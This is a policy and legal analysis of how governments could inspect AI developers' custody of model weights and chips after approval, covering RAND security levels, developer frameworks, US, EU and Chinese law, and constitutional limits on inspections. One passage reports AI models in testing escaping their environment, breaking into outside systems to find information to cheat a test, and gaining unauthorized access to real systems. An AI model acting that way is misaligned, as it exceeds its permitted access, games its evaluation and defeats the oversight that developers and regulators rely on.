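# Inspecting the Custody and Security of AI Model Weights and Chips After Approval

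## Model weights, chips and what an approval leaves unchecked

In a post-approval inspection, an outside party checks that a company still protects its artificial intelligence (AI) models and chips as its approval requires. An approval is any official permission that lets a developer or operator proceed, such as a licence, registration, authorization or export licence. Some AI developers, models and chip exports now need one, and others may soon. The approving authority judges an application at one point in time, but the holder keeps the models and chips long afterwards, and their security then depends on what the holder does.

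### Weights, compute and custody

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent the model's knowledge. They are stored as data, and *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit US research organisation RAND, put the size of the leading models of the time in the terabytes. Nearly everything expensive about a model goes into producing its weights. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the developers also had to supply the training data and the engineering methods.

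A thief who copies the weights skips all of this. According to RAND, running the stolen model then requires only its architecture and computing power. The architecture is the structure that the weights fit into, which many engineers know and a thief might infer from the weights. The computing power costs an estimated less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also escapes the developer's restrictions. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse requests and ban accounts because customers reach the model only through its service, which a thief doesn't need. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless" for models that anyone can download, since their users also hold the weights.

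Copying also leaves the original in place, so the owner's service keeps running and the owner may never learn of the theft. Copying can be quick, too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) starts from the assumption that a covert theft could take minutes or hours. Nobody can then undo the theft, because the thief can make more copies and a court order has no effect on copies that nobody can find. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true if a leak does not count as a theft. The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened, because, as RAND noted, the most capable intruders usually go undiscovered for years.

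Compute means high-end AI chips and the data centres that house them. Unlike a file of model weights, a chip cannot be copied, and removing one leaves an empty slot that an inspector can see. But the holder can ship the chip abroad, resell it, or leave it in place and rent it out remotely. Because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, control over chips probably hinders a rival who must build a model from scratch far more than a thief who already has the weights.

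Having custody of an item means being responsible for it and knowing where it is, who can reach it and who has done so. A company with strong locks still has poor custody if it cannot list every copy of its weights. Custody is not a useful idea for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public.

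### RAND's attackers and security levels

Much of the vocabulary of weight security comes from the 2024 RAND report. Its researchers interviewed about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning ways in which an attacker might get at the weights. These run from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampering by suppliers and armed break-in. RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and had the experts estimate how feasible each method was for each class. Every security level (SL) is the protection it takes to stop the matching class:

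- SL1 should stop amateurs, including experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, who put in moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups and disgruntled employees.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that they can mount more than 100 times a year.
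- SL5 should stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 must also meet the requirements of SL1 and SL2. Eight of the 38 methods are probably within reach of only the top two classes of attacker, so a company preparing for criminals could overlook them. Strong security in one place does not make up for a gap in another. In RAND's example, a well-defended organisation keeps an additional, less secure copy of its weights, and a thief steals that copy.

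The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) now specifies controls for that level, though *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still places protecting weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

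The levels have a more practical limitation for inspectors, because each is defined by the attacker it should stop, and nobody can confirm on a site visit that a building would withstand an intelligence agency. An inspector can confirm specific measures, such as that a door is locked or that an account needs two people to open it. RAND listed measures for each level, but warned that the lists were "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Somebody therefore has to turn the level into specific requirements before an inspection can begin.

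One advantage of inspecting weights is that they are a definite thing. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the RAND framework to the methods and know-how behind AI systems, and found that these generally have no single digital form. They are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

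### What developers claim in 2026

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adopts the goals of RAND's security levels but not the lists of measures. For models that could severely increase the harm from cyberattacks, mass manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for one that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. An official could not enforce these levels as written, because they are recommendations and Google may also proceed if it judges the security adequate on other grounds, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

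Anthropic uses its own scale. When it released Claude Opus 4, it put its "ASL-3" standard into effect, which covers the protection of weights as well as misuse (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the security test, which requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope include criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that do not single out a target. Anthropic left determined theft by states to a higher standard, and in May 2025 it also excluded sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. The result looks roughly like RAND's SL3, except that it does not cover the most dangerous employees.

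Anthropic's position on insiders may have changed since. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, interprets the new version as keeping the ASL-3 protections for all its models and requiring protection against insiders. By thezvi's account, Anthropic also mentions RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, though that doesn't amount to a claim that Anthropic has reached SL4.

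METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates Anthropic's rewrite, lists twelve developers with a published safety policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers commit to securing weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. A government that granted approvals based on these policies would rely on self-attestation, the holder's own statement that it meets a standard, with no outside check.

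### Approving, inspecting, auditing and evaluating

The authority decides whether a holder may proceed, and often attaches conditions to its permission. It works mainly from an application, which may include a security plan, where the holder explains how it will meet the security standard.

Inspectors examine actual conditions at the holder's site or on its systems. For example, they check whether the weights are on the machine named in the plan, whether the lock on the room works, and whether someone who has left the company can still log in. They record each failure to meet the standard as a finding, graded by seriousness.

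An audit checks records and procedures against fixed criteria, usually over a period such as a year. Often a private firm does the audit and the holder pays for it. An auditor can establish that the company reviewed its access list every month, while an inspector can pick a name from that list and ask to see what the account opens. Audits and inspections overlap, and one visit may include both, but a company can pass an audit of its paperwork even if the lock on its door is broken.

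Evaluators test a model's behaviour by giving it tasks and measuring what it can do and what it refuses to do. The results help to decide how much security the weights need, since a model that can help to build weapons needs more protection. They don't show who has the weights, so an approval based on careful evaluation may be right about the model but still wrong about its custody. Microsoft and NVIDIA made a related point in a joint paper on open-weight models, which Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Their concern was whether a downloaded file is genuine. Testing reveals even less about theft, because a perfect copy on a thief's server gives no sign in its answers that it is stolen.

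### What can change after an approval

Ordinary work creates more copies of a model's weights. RAND considered five settings in which a developer must protect a model, from training and research to running it for customers or on a customer's premises. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, but expected the practice to fade.

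The sites that host a model's weights change with the market. In June 2026, according to Security Point Break (2026), Anthropic offered its model Fable 5 through its own service and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each new host may put the weights on machines that the original security plan does not describe, in buildings where another company employs the guards and technicians.

Staff also change, so an access list that was correct on the day of the approval can be out of date once someone resigns. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought security was impossible unless a company cut the number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

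New versions of a model can make it unclear what the authority approved. Google assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first outside release, but repeats the full assessment for later versions only if it judges that capabilities have risen enough to matter. Risk ratings can also change between versions. By the time Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low".

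A site that met SL3 when it was approved could later fall below it, even if its defenses haven't changed, because attackers improve. RAND's feasibility scores describe 2024, and its researchers expected new attack methods to appear and old ones to become easier.

The developer's own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks independently, are a newer concern. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By OpenAI's account, they were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's own models, running without cyber safeguards for testing, gained unauthorized access to real systems. None of these incidents was a theft of weights,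 but an agent working inside a developer's network has some of the access an employee has. Google wants its security to prevent a model from copying itself out, but acknowledges that RAND did not design its security levels with misalignment in mind.

Safeguards sometimes lapse. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed that the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. rud.is (2026) adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. The filters guard against misuse, so the lapse is not direct evidence about the security of weights, but it makes it harder to assume that a company always knows the state of its own controls.

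### Who approves and who inspects in other fields

Governments have long combined approval with later inspection for items whose loss could do great harm. The table lists the responsible US bodies, except for nuclear material, which an international agency inspects in many countries.

| Regime | Item held | Approving body | Inspecting body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Uranium and plutonium in civil use | National nuclear regulator | International Atomic Energy Agency, alongside the national regulator |
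| Reactors | Nuclear power plants and their fuel | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | NRC |
| Radioactive sources | Radioactive material for medicine and industry | NRC, or a state that has an agreement with it | NRC or that state |
| Pathogens | Dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins | Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run jointly | Federal Select Agent Program |
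| Chemical plants | Chemicals that an attacker could steal or release | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | CISA |
| Firearms dealers | Guns in stock and the records of their sale | Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) | ATF |
| Exported weapons | Military equipment in foreign hands | State Department | Embassy staff and Defense Department personnel |

The row on chemical plants describes the federal security programme as it worked until Congress let its legal authority lapse in 2023. In most of the domestic regimes, the same body grants permission and sends the inspectors. Exported weapons are harder to inspect because the inspector works on another state's territory and depends on that state's cooperation. The same difficulty arises for AI chips once they leave the country that licensed their export.

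## The legal right to inspect an AI developer

Inspectors of nuclear plants, pathogen laboratories and gun shops have a legal right to enter the sites they inspect. As of early December 2026, no US or European law clearly gives officials the same right to see how an AI developer stores its weights. Illinois comes closest by requiring its large developers, from 2028, to hire a private auditor every year who can check how they protect at least some of their weights. In China, the police have broader powers to enter internet companies' premises.

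Most of the new AI rules concern a model's release, including what the model can do, who may use it and what its developer must publish. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, warned against regulating only that stage, because a competing country could steal a model from an insecure computing cluster during training. He suggested that the data centre, the training run and the release might each need a licence, with conditions such as access controls, insider-threat programmes and hardware protection for the weights. Neither Congress nor any of the states discussed below has adopted that structure.

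### Federal measures in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

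The order contains nothing on inspecting how developers store their weights. It mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the government's access, so they mainly protect the developer from careless or disloyal officials. It also rules out reading this part as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer can therefore decline to take part, and an official who wanted to see its servers would need other legal authority.

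The framework itself may go further, but outsiders can't tell. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, wrote in mid-October that the administration had not published it, so even which models it covered was unclear. As his title suggests, a voluntary scheme can work like a licence if companies feel unable to refuse. They would then be following conditions that no outside inspector could hold them to.

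Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to stop a release by imposing export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for the public. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, reported for CNN that Anthropic had to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for its customers. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States, which is probably why the ban covered Anthropic's staff. The government acted after Amazon found what it considered a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic called the technique simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses.

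Commerce eased the controls on 26 June and withdrew them on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Lutnick said, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments involves an outside party visiting the company.

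Export law could support more checking than the Commerce Department asked for. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also underlies the controls on AI chips, lets the department demand records from covered companies and inspect controlled items. A licence to export a model could set conditions on where the holder stores the weights and who can access them. But Anthropic no longer needs a licence, so it has no licence conditions to inspect. Export law is also an awkward basis for routine security inspections because it governs transfers to foreigners, and a developer with a poorly protected server in the United States has not exported anything until a foreign national gains access to it.

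The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI at first restricted it to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". As with Anthropic, officials were deciding who could use the model, and the publicly known terms let the developer decide how to store it.

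On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary. An auditor's access therefore depends on what the company agrees to. A company could leave weight storage out of the auditor's contract or offer only a summary of its policies.

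### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have gone further than the federal government. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the third comprehensive state law on frontier AI, after California's and New York's, and as sharing their core template. Under that template, which relies on disclosure, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

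California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) lists the means of enforcement: reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whistleblower protections, and civil penalties that the Attorney General can seek. SB 53 does not give state officials a right to enter the developer's premises, so they depend mostly on the developer's own account unless an employee speaks up or an incident becomes known.

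New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles the California law but also requires large developers to register. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) found no counterpart in either state to the audit that Illinois will require.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in early July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act takes effect in two stages (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement identifies the company, its main owners, its offices in the state and its contacts, but it doesn't have to say where the company keeps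 its weights. The requirement is closer to a registration than to a licence, because the Act gives no grounds for rejecting a complete statement.

From 1 January 2028, the Act requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers the security of "unreleased model weights", in almost the same terms as California's. The Act does not define "unreleased". If it means weights the developer has not published, the duty covers nearly every closed model. If it means weights of models not yet on the market, the duty ends when customers start using the model, even though its weights are still secret and probably more valuable than before. The first reading fits the purpose of the rule much better, but a developer could argue for the second.

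Each large developer must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Because the developer must follow its own framework, the auditor can test whether it protects weights in the ways it committed to there. If the framework says that two employees must approve every transfer of weights, the auditor can ask for records of those approvals. The auditor has much less to test if the framework mentions only "appropriate safeguards". The Act sets no minimum level of security, such as RAND's SL3.

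Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work. This probably includes access logs and network diagrams, but it is less clear that it includes inspecting the live system or the server room. The Act mentions "on-premise review" only as a restriction that a developer may impose to protect its secrets, along with bans on copying and note-taking. So an auditor may well be let into the building only to read documents. Many weights are stored in cloud companies' data centres, and the Act does not require those companies to let the auditor in.

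State officials learn even less. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The permitted reasons for redaction include protecting trade secrets and the developer's cybersecurity, which could cover most of what an auditor would write about weight storage. Officials can request access to the report, but the same redactions apply. The Attorney General could probably obtain the redacted parts in a lawsuit, but the redactions may hide the problem that would justify suing.

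The duty to report incidents doesn't fill this gap. Illinois developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the category written for theft of weights covers a theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". California's definition has the same limit. This seems a serious weakness in the template, because a foreign intelligence service could steal a complete copy of a developer's best model and the developer would have no clear duty to tell either state until someone got hurt.

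Illinois also lets a developer comply with a federal law instead, if the state has designated it an adequate substitute. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. No federal law currently does.

California has since begun regulating the auditors themselves. Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, presented it as the country's first framework for independently assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them, for instance after lapses in their own cybersecurity. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly does not require any developer to hire one. A developer's main incentive to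 do so is that a court can consider the audit as evidence if someone sues over harm from the model.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarizes a companion law that creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. Registered auditors must also meet independence standards, which are relevant to deciding who should inspect. The two laws may produce a supply of competent auditors, but neither gives them access to a developer that doesn't want an audit.

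### What the European Commission may examine

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Providers must notify the Commission of such a model but don't need the Commission's approval to release it. The security duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

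Article 91 lets the Commission request documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. It could ask for a provider's security plan, a list of the sites that hold weights, or the results of a simulated attack. Providers can face fines for supplying incorrect or misleading information. The Commission's power is stronger than that of the US states because officials can choose what to ask for and don't have to wait for an incident or an annual report. But the Commission still receives the company's own description of its security.

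If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model to check the provider's compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which other software sends requests to the model. These purposes are broad enough to include the security duty, but the tools are mostly suited to testing a model's behaviour rather than its custody. "Further appropriate technical means" might include remote inspection of the storage systems, but a provider would have good reason to contest that reading.

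Nothing in these articles allows the Commission to enter a provider's premises. By contrast, the Digital Services Act lets the Commission inspect the premises of the largest online platforms, and EU competition law has long allowed surprise visits to companies. The AI Act does include site visits by market surveillance authorities, and as adopted in 2024 it gave the AI Office those authorities' powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model. But those powers concern the duties attached to the finished system, so using them to examine how the underlying weights are stored would take a creative reading. The Commission also could not inspect sites in the United States, where the largest American developers keep much of their infrastructure, without American consent.

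### China

Chinese law gives officials much broader access. Police rules from 2018 allow officers to enter the offices and machine rooms of internet service companies to check whether the companies meet their cybersecurity duties, and to test their systems remotely. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for public services that could influence opinion. They also oblige providers to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. These rules mainly serve network security and content control, and they set no particular standard for weights, but they would make it easier for an official to get in to see a server. In October 2026 China added a draft export catalogue and interim registration. An export catalogue governs what may leave the country rather than security at the developer's own site.

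### Proposals before Congress

The best-documented federal bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking the bill and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override state AI laws only where they are less strict, so it could leave the Illinois audit in place. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements covering AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. An audit of that process might cover who can access the weights, including the developer's own AI agents, but the reported changes don't include inspection of how developers store the weights.

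The American AI Security Act and a draft bill from Anthropic are still proposals, so neither gives anyone access to a developer. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They have promised more oversight of AI companies, but Trump could veto a licensing law, and his executive order suggests he has little sympathy for one.

The table compares these measures as they stood in early December 2026.

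| Measure | Status | Before release | After release | Entry to check stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force; framework unpublished as of mid-October | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | Nothing in the order | No |
| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Withdrawn on 30 June | Export licence while the controls lasted | Anthropic's promises to fix and report problems | Only through general export powers |
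| White House accord | Signed on 29 September; voluntary | No approval | External auditor | Only if the company agrees |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published framework and model report | Incident reports | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted; main dates in 2028 and 2029 | No approval | Optional audits | Only if the company agrees |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Registration and disclosure | Incident reports | None in the template it shares with California |
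| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Enacted; main dates in 2027 and 2028 | Disclosure statement | Annual independent audit | Necessary materials for the auditor; no entry for officials |
| EU AI Act | Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Notification | Information requests and model evaluations | No clear power |
| Chinese rules | In force; export catalogue in draft | Assessment and filing for some public services | Inspections by police and regulators | Yes, under general cybersecurity rules |
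| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | None reported | Audits of AI-led AI development | None reported |

### When US officials need a warrant

Any federal or state law giving officials a right to enter an AI developer's premises would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant. Inspectors still generally need a warrant to enter, without consent, the parts of a business that are closed to the public, which would certainly include a developer's server room.

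The Court applied the rule to a whole federal programme in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), after the owner of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho turned away a federal workplace-safety inspector. The statute allowed inspections without a warrant at nearly every private employer in the country, and the Court held this unconstitutional. But it also made the warrant easy to get. An inspector who doesn't suspect a violation can get one by showing a judge that the site was chosen under a general plan based on neutral criteria. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the firm, so the visit can still be a surprise.

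Courts make an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners can expect less privacy. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), a federal agent without a warrant asked to see the locked storeroom of a pawnshop owner licensed to sell guns, and found two sawed-off rifles. The Gun Control Act authorized the inspection. The Court upheld the search because gun dealers could easily hide illegal weapons if inspectors had to give warning, and because anyone who takes a gun dealer's licence knows that inspections come with it.

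*New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard, set three conditions for such inspections in a closely regulated industry:

- The government must have a substantial interest behind the regulation.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to further it.
- The law must do the work of a warrant, by telling owners that they face regular inspections for a defined purpose and by limiting the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

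The exception is narrow. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a city rule that let the police inspect guest registers on demand. The Court said it had only ever treated four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, even though they needed licences and had to follow many rules, because nothing inherent in running a hotel posed a clear and significant risk to the public. The city could still demand the registers, but it first had to give owners a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. If the police feared that a hotel would alter its register, they could guard the register in the meantime.

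### Whether AI development would qualify

Today, AI development almost certainly would not count as a closely regulated industry open to warrantless inspection. The federal government has no mandatory licensing of AI developers, and state laws mostly require them to publish and report information. Los Angeles regulated its hotels in more detail than Illinois will regulate AI companies, and the Supreme Court still held in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* that hotels were not closely regulated.

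This could change if Congress passed a licensing law with detailed security standards. The Court has rejected the idea that only old industries can be closely regulated, which would weaken developers' argument that a few years of regulation is too short a history. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld mine inspections, it observed that a test based on age would absurdly exclude new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power. The Court also emphasized inherent danger in *Patel*, and several legislatures have now accepted that frontier models could cause catastrophes. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

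A law limited to frontier developers would also avoid the main problem in *Barlow's*, where the statute covered almost every workplace. The computing and revenue thresholds in Illinois cover only a small number of very large companies. But the danger of AI is more contested than that of guns or explosives in a mine, and the hazard arises from what a thief might do with the weights later. It would be unwise to design an inspection regime that fails if a court disagrees with the legislature about the danger.

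Warrantless inspections would also have to meet the *Burger* conditions, of which necessity is the hardest. Protecting weights from theft is surely a substantial interest, and a careful statute could define the inspection, for example by limiting visits to working hours, to the systems that hold covered weights and to the records of who has used them, leaving out research plans and customers' conversations. Some checks do need surprise, because an employee can delete an unauthorized copy or change an access setting in seconds, much faster than a gun dealer can move his stock. But under *Barlow's*, a judge can issue a warrant in secret, which preserves that surprise. The government would have to explain why even a secret warrant is too slow, and it probably couldn't do so for a planned visit to a known company.

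This suggests that legislators should not rely on the exception at all. They could give inspectors a statutory right of entry, require them to select sites under a neutral plan, and let them get a warrant if a company refuses. For access lists and logs, legislators could authorize the kind of demand that *Patel* allows, along with an order to preserve the records while the company objects. The constitutional limits would then add some paperwork and occasionally a delay, but would not prevent the inspections.

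A statute would also have to account for cloud companies. If a developer rents space in another company's data centre, the developer has a privacy interest in its data and the owner has one in the building. A warrant or right of entry that names only the developer may not allow an inspector into the building. The law could solve this by covering every site that holds approved weights, whoever owns it.

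The Fourth Amendment can also apply to private auditors. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied it to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules, because the government had done so much to bring the tests about. Developers could argue that the same reasoning applies to an Illinois auditor. That argument seems weaker than the one in *Skinner*, since the developer chooses the auditor, may impose security restrictions, and sends the state a redacted report. It would be stronger if the state chose the auditor or dictated which rooms to search.

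### Consent as a condition of the licence

It may seem simpler to make every licence holder agree to inspections in advance. An inspector needs no warrant if an employee with authority lets them in on the day, and the Court in *Barlow's* expected most businesses to do this. A holder that depends on the government's goodwill for its next approval would rarely refuse. The legal question is whether the holder's signature on the licence is still valid consent if it later objects.

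*Biswell* supports the condition, since the Court noted that the dealer had chosen a regulated trade and accepted a licence. In *Barlow's*, the Court similarly said that licensed businesses in effect consent to the restrictions of their trade. But in both cases the Court was discussing industries already covered by the exception for close regulation, and in *Patel* the hotels' licences did not bring them within it. If a licence were enough by itself, a city could make bakeries and bookshops give up their Fourth Amendment rights by requiring licences.

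Courts also limit what the government can demand in exchange for a permit, under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. The clearest tests come from disputes over building permits. In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the Supreme Court required a condition to be connected to the harm the permit was meant to control and roughly proportionate to it. Nobody knows whether courts would use the same test for AI licences, but it is a useful guide. Letting inspectors check access to the approved weights is obviously connected to the risk of theft, while letting them into every office and email account at any hour is not.

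How freely the holder consented also matters. A company that wants early access to government computing or a defence contract can turn down either one and stay in business. A company that needs a licence to release any frontier model has little choice, so a judge may give its consent less weight.

Consent therefore helps, but it works best alongside a warrant procedure. The licence could require cooperation with inspections of a stated scope. If the holder refused, the inspector would leave and apply for a warrant, and the authority could treat the refusal as a breach of the licence. The holder could then dispute the inspection in court without an official forcing entry. But a guilty holder might gain time to remove evidence, which is another reason for a duty to preserve logs.

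### The free-speech objection

Some developers could object to the licence itself on First Amendment grounds. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require a speaker to get permission before publishing, and requiring a licence to release weights would be such a rule if publishing weights is speech.

The best precedents for this argument come from disputes over encryption software in the 1990s. Export rules required a licence to post encryption programs online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the rules were an unlawful restraint on speech because they gave officials wide discretion without firm time limits or proper court review. The full court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the decision is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals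 court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Weights differ considerably from source code. A programmer can learn how an encryption method works by reading its source code, but nobody can understand what a model will do by reading its weights. This makes weights look more like a machine part than an essay. But researchers study published weights and build on them, and a developer may publish them to support a scientific claim or to express a belief in open technology.

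Even if weights are partly speech, the government can regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function. Courts usually allow such a restriction if it serves a substantial interest and burdens speech no more than necessary. A rule about a model's capacity to help with cyberattacks could meet this test, while a rule about the political opinions in its answers would face a much stricter one.

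*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway. That seems sensible, since the protections would be useful even if courts decided that weights aren't speech. The standard model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case on film censorship. It requires that the censor decide quickly, that the applicant have prompt access to a court, and that the censor bear the burden of proving the film is unprotected. Later cases add that officials need clear criteria, so that they can't refuse permission because they dislike the speaker. If the federal framework became mandatory, it would have trouble meeting that requirement, because outsiders have not seen its criteria.

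The objection has much less force against inspections of custody. Checking how a developer secures its unreleased weights doesn't prevent it from publishing anything, and the check is the same whatever the model's output. A problem arises if a security duty forbids a developer from giving its weights away, because the duty then acts as a ban on open release. California and Illinois avoid this by limiting their security duties to unreleased weights, so a developer may still publish its weights, after which there is no custody to inspect.

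Free speech law could still affect how inspectors gain access. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed police with a warrant to search a student newspaper's offices for photographs of a violent protest, but it insisted that judges apply the warrant requirements with particular care when the First Amendment may protect the material. If courts came to regard weights as speech, inspecting them without a warrant would be even harder to justify.

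## Security standards and the inspection visit

An inspector records a finding by comparing what is on the site with a written requirement. The EU AI Act's duty to ensure adequate cybersecurity is too general for this, because an inspector who found an unlocked server cabinet would have to decide alone whether the company's security as a whole was still adequate. Regulators in other fields write two kinds of more usable standards. A prescriptive standard specifies the measure the holder must take, while an outcome standard specifies a result and lets the holder choose the measures.

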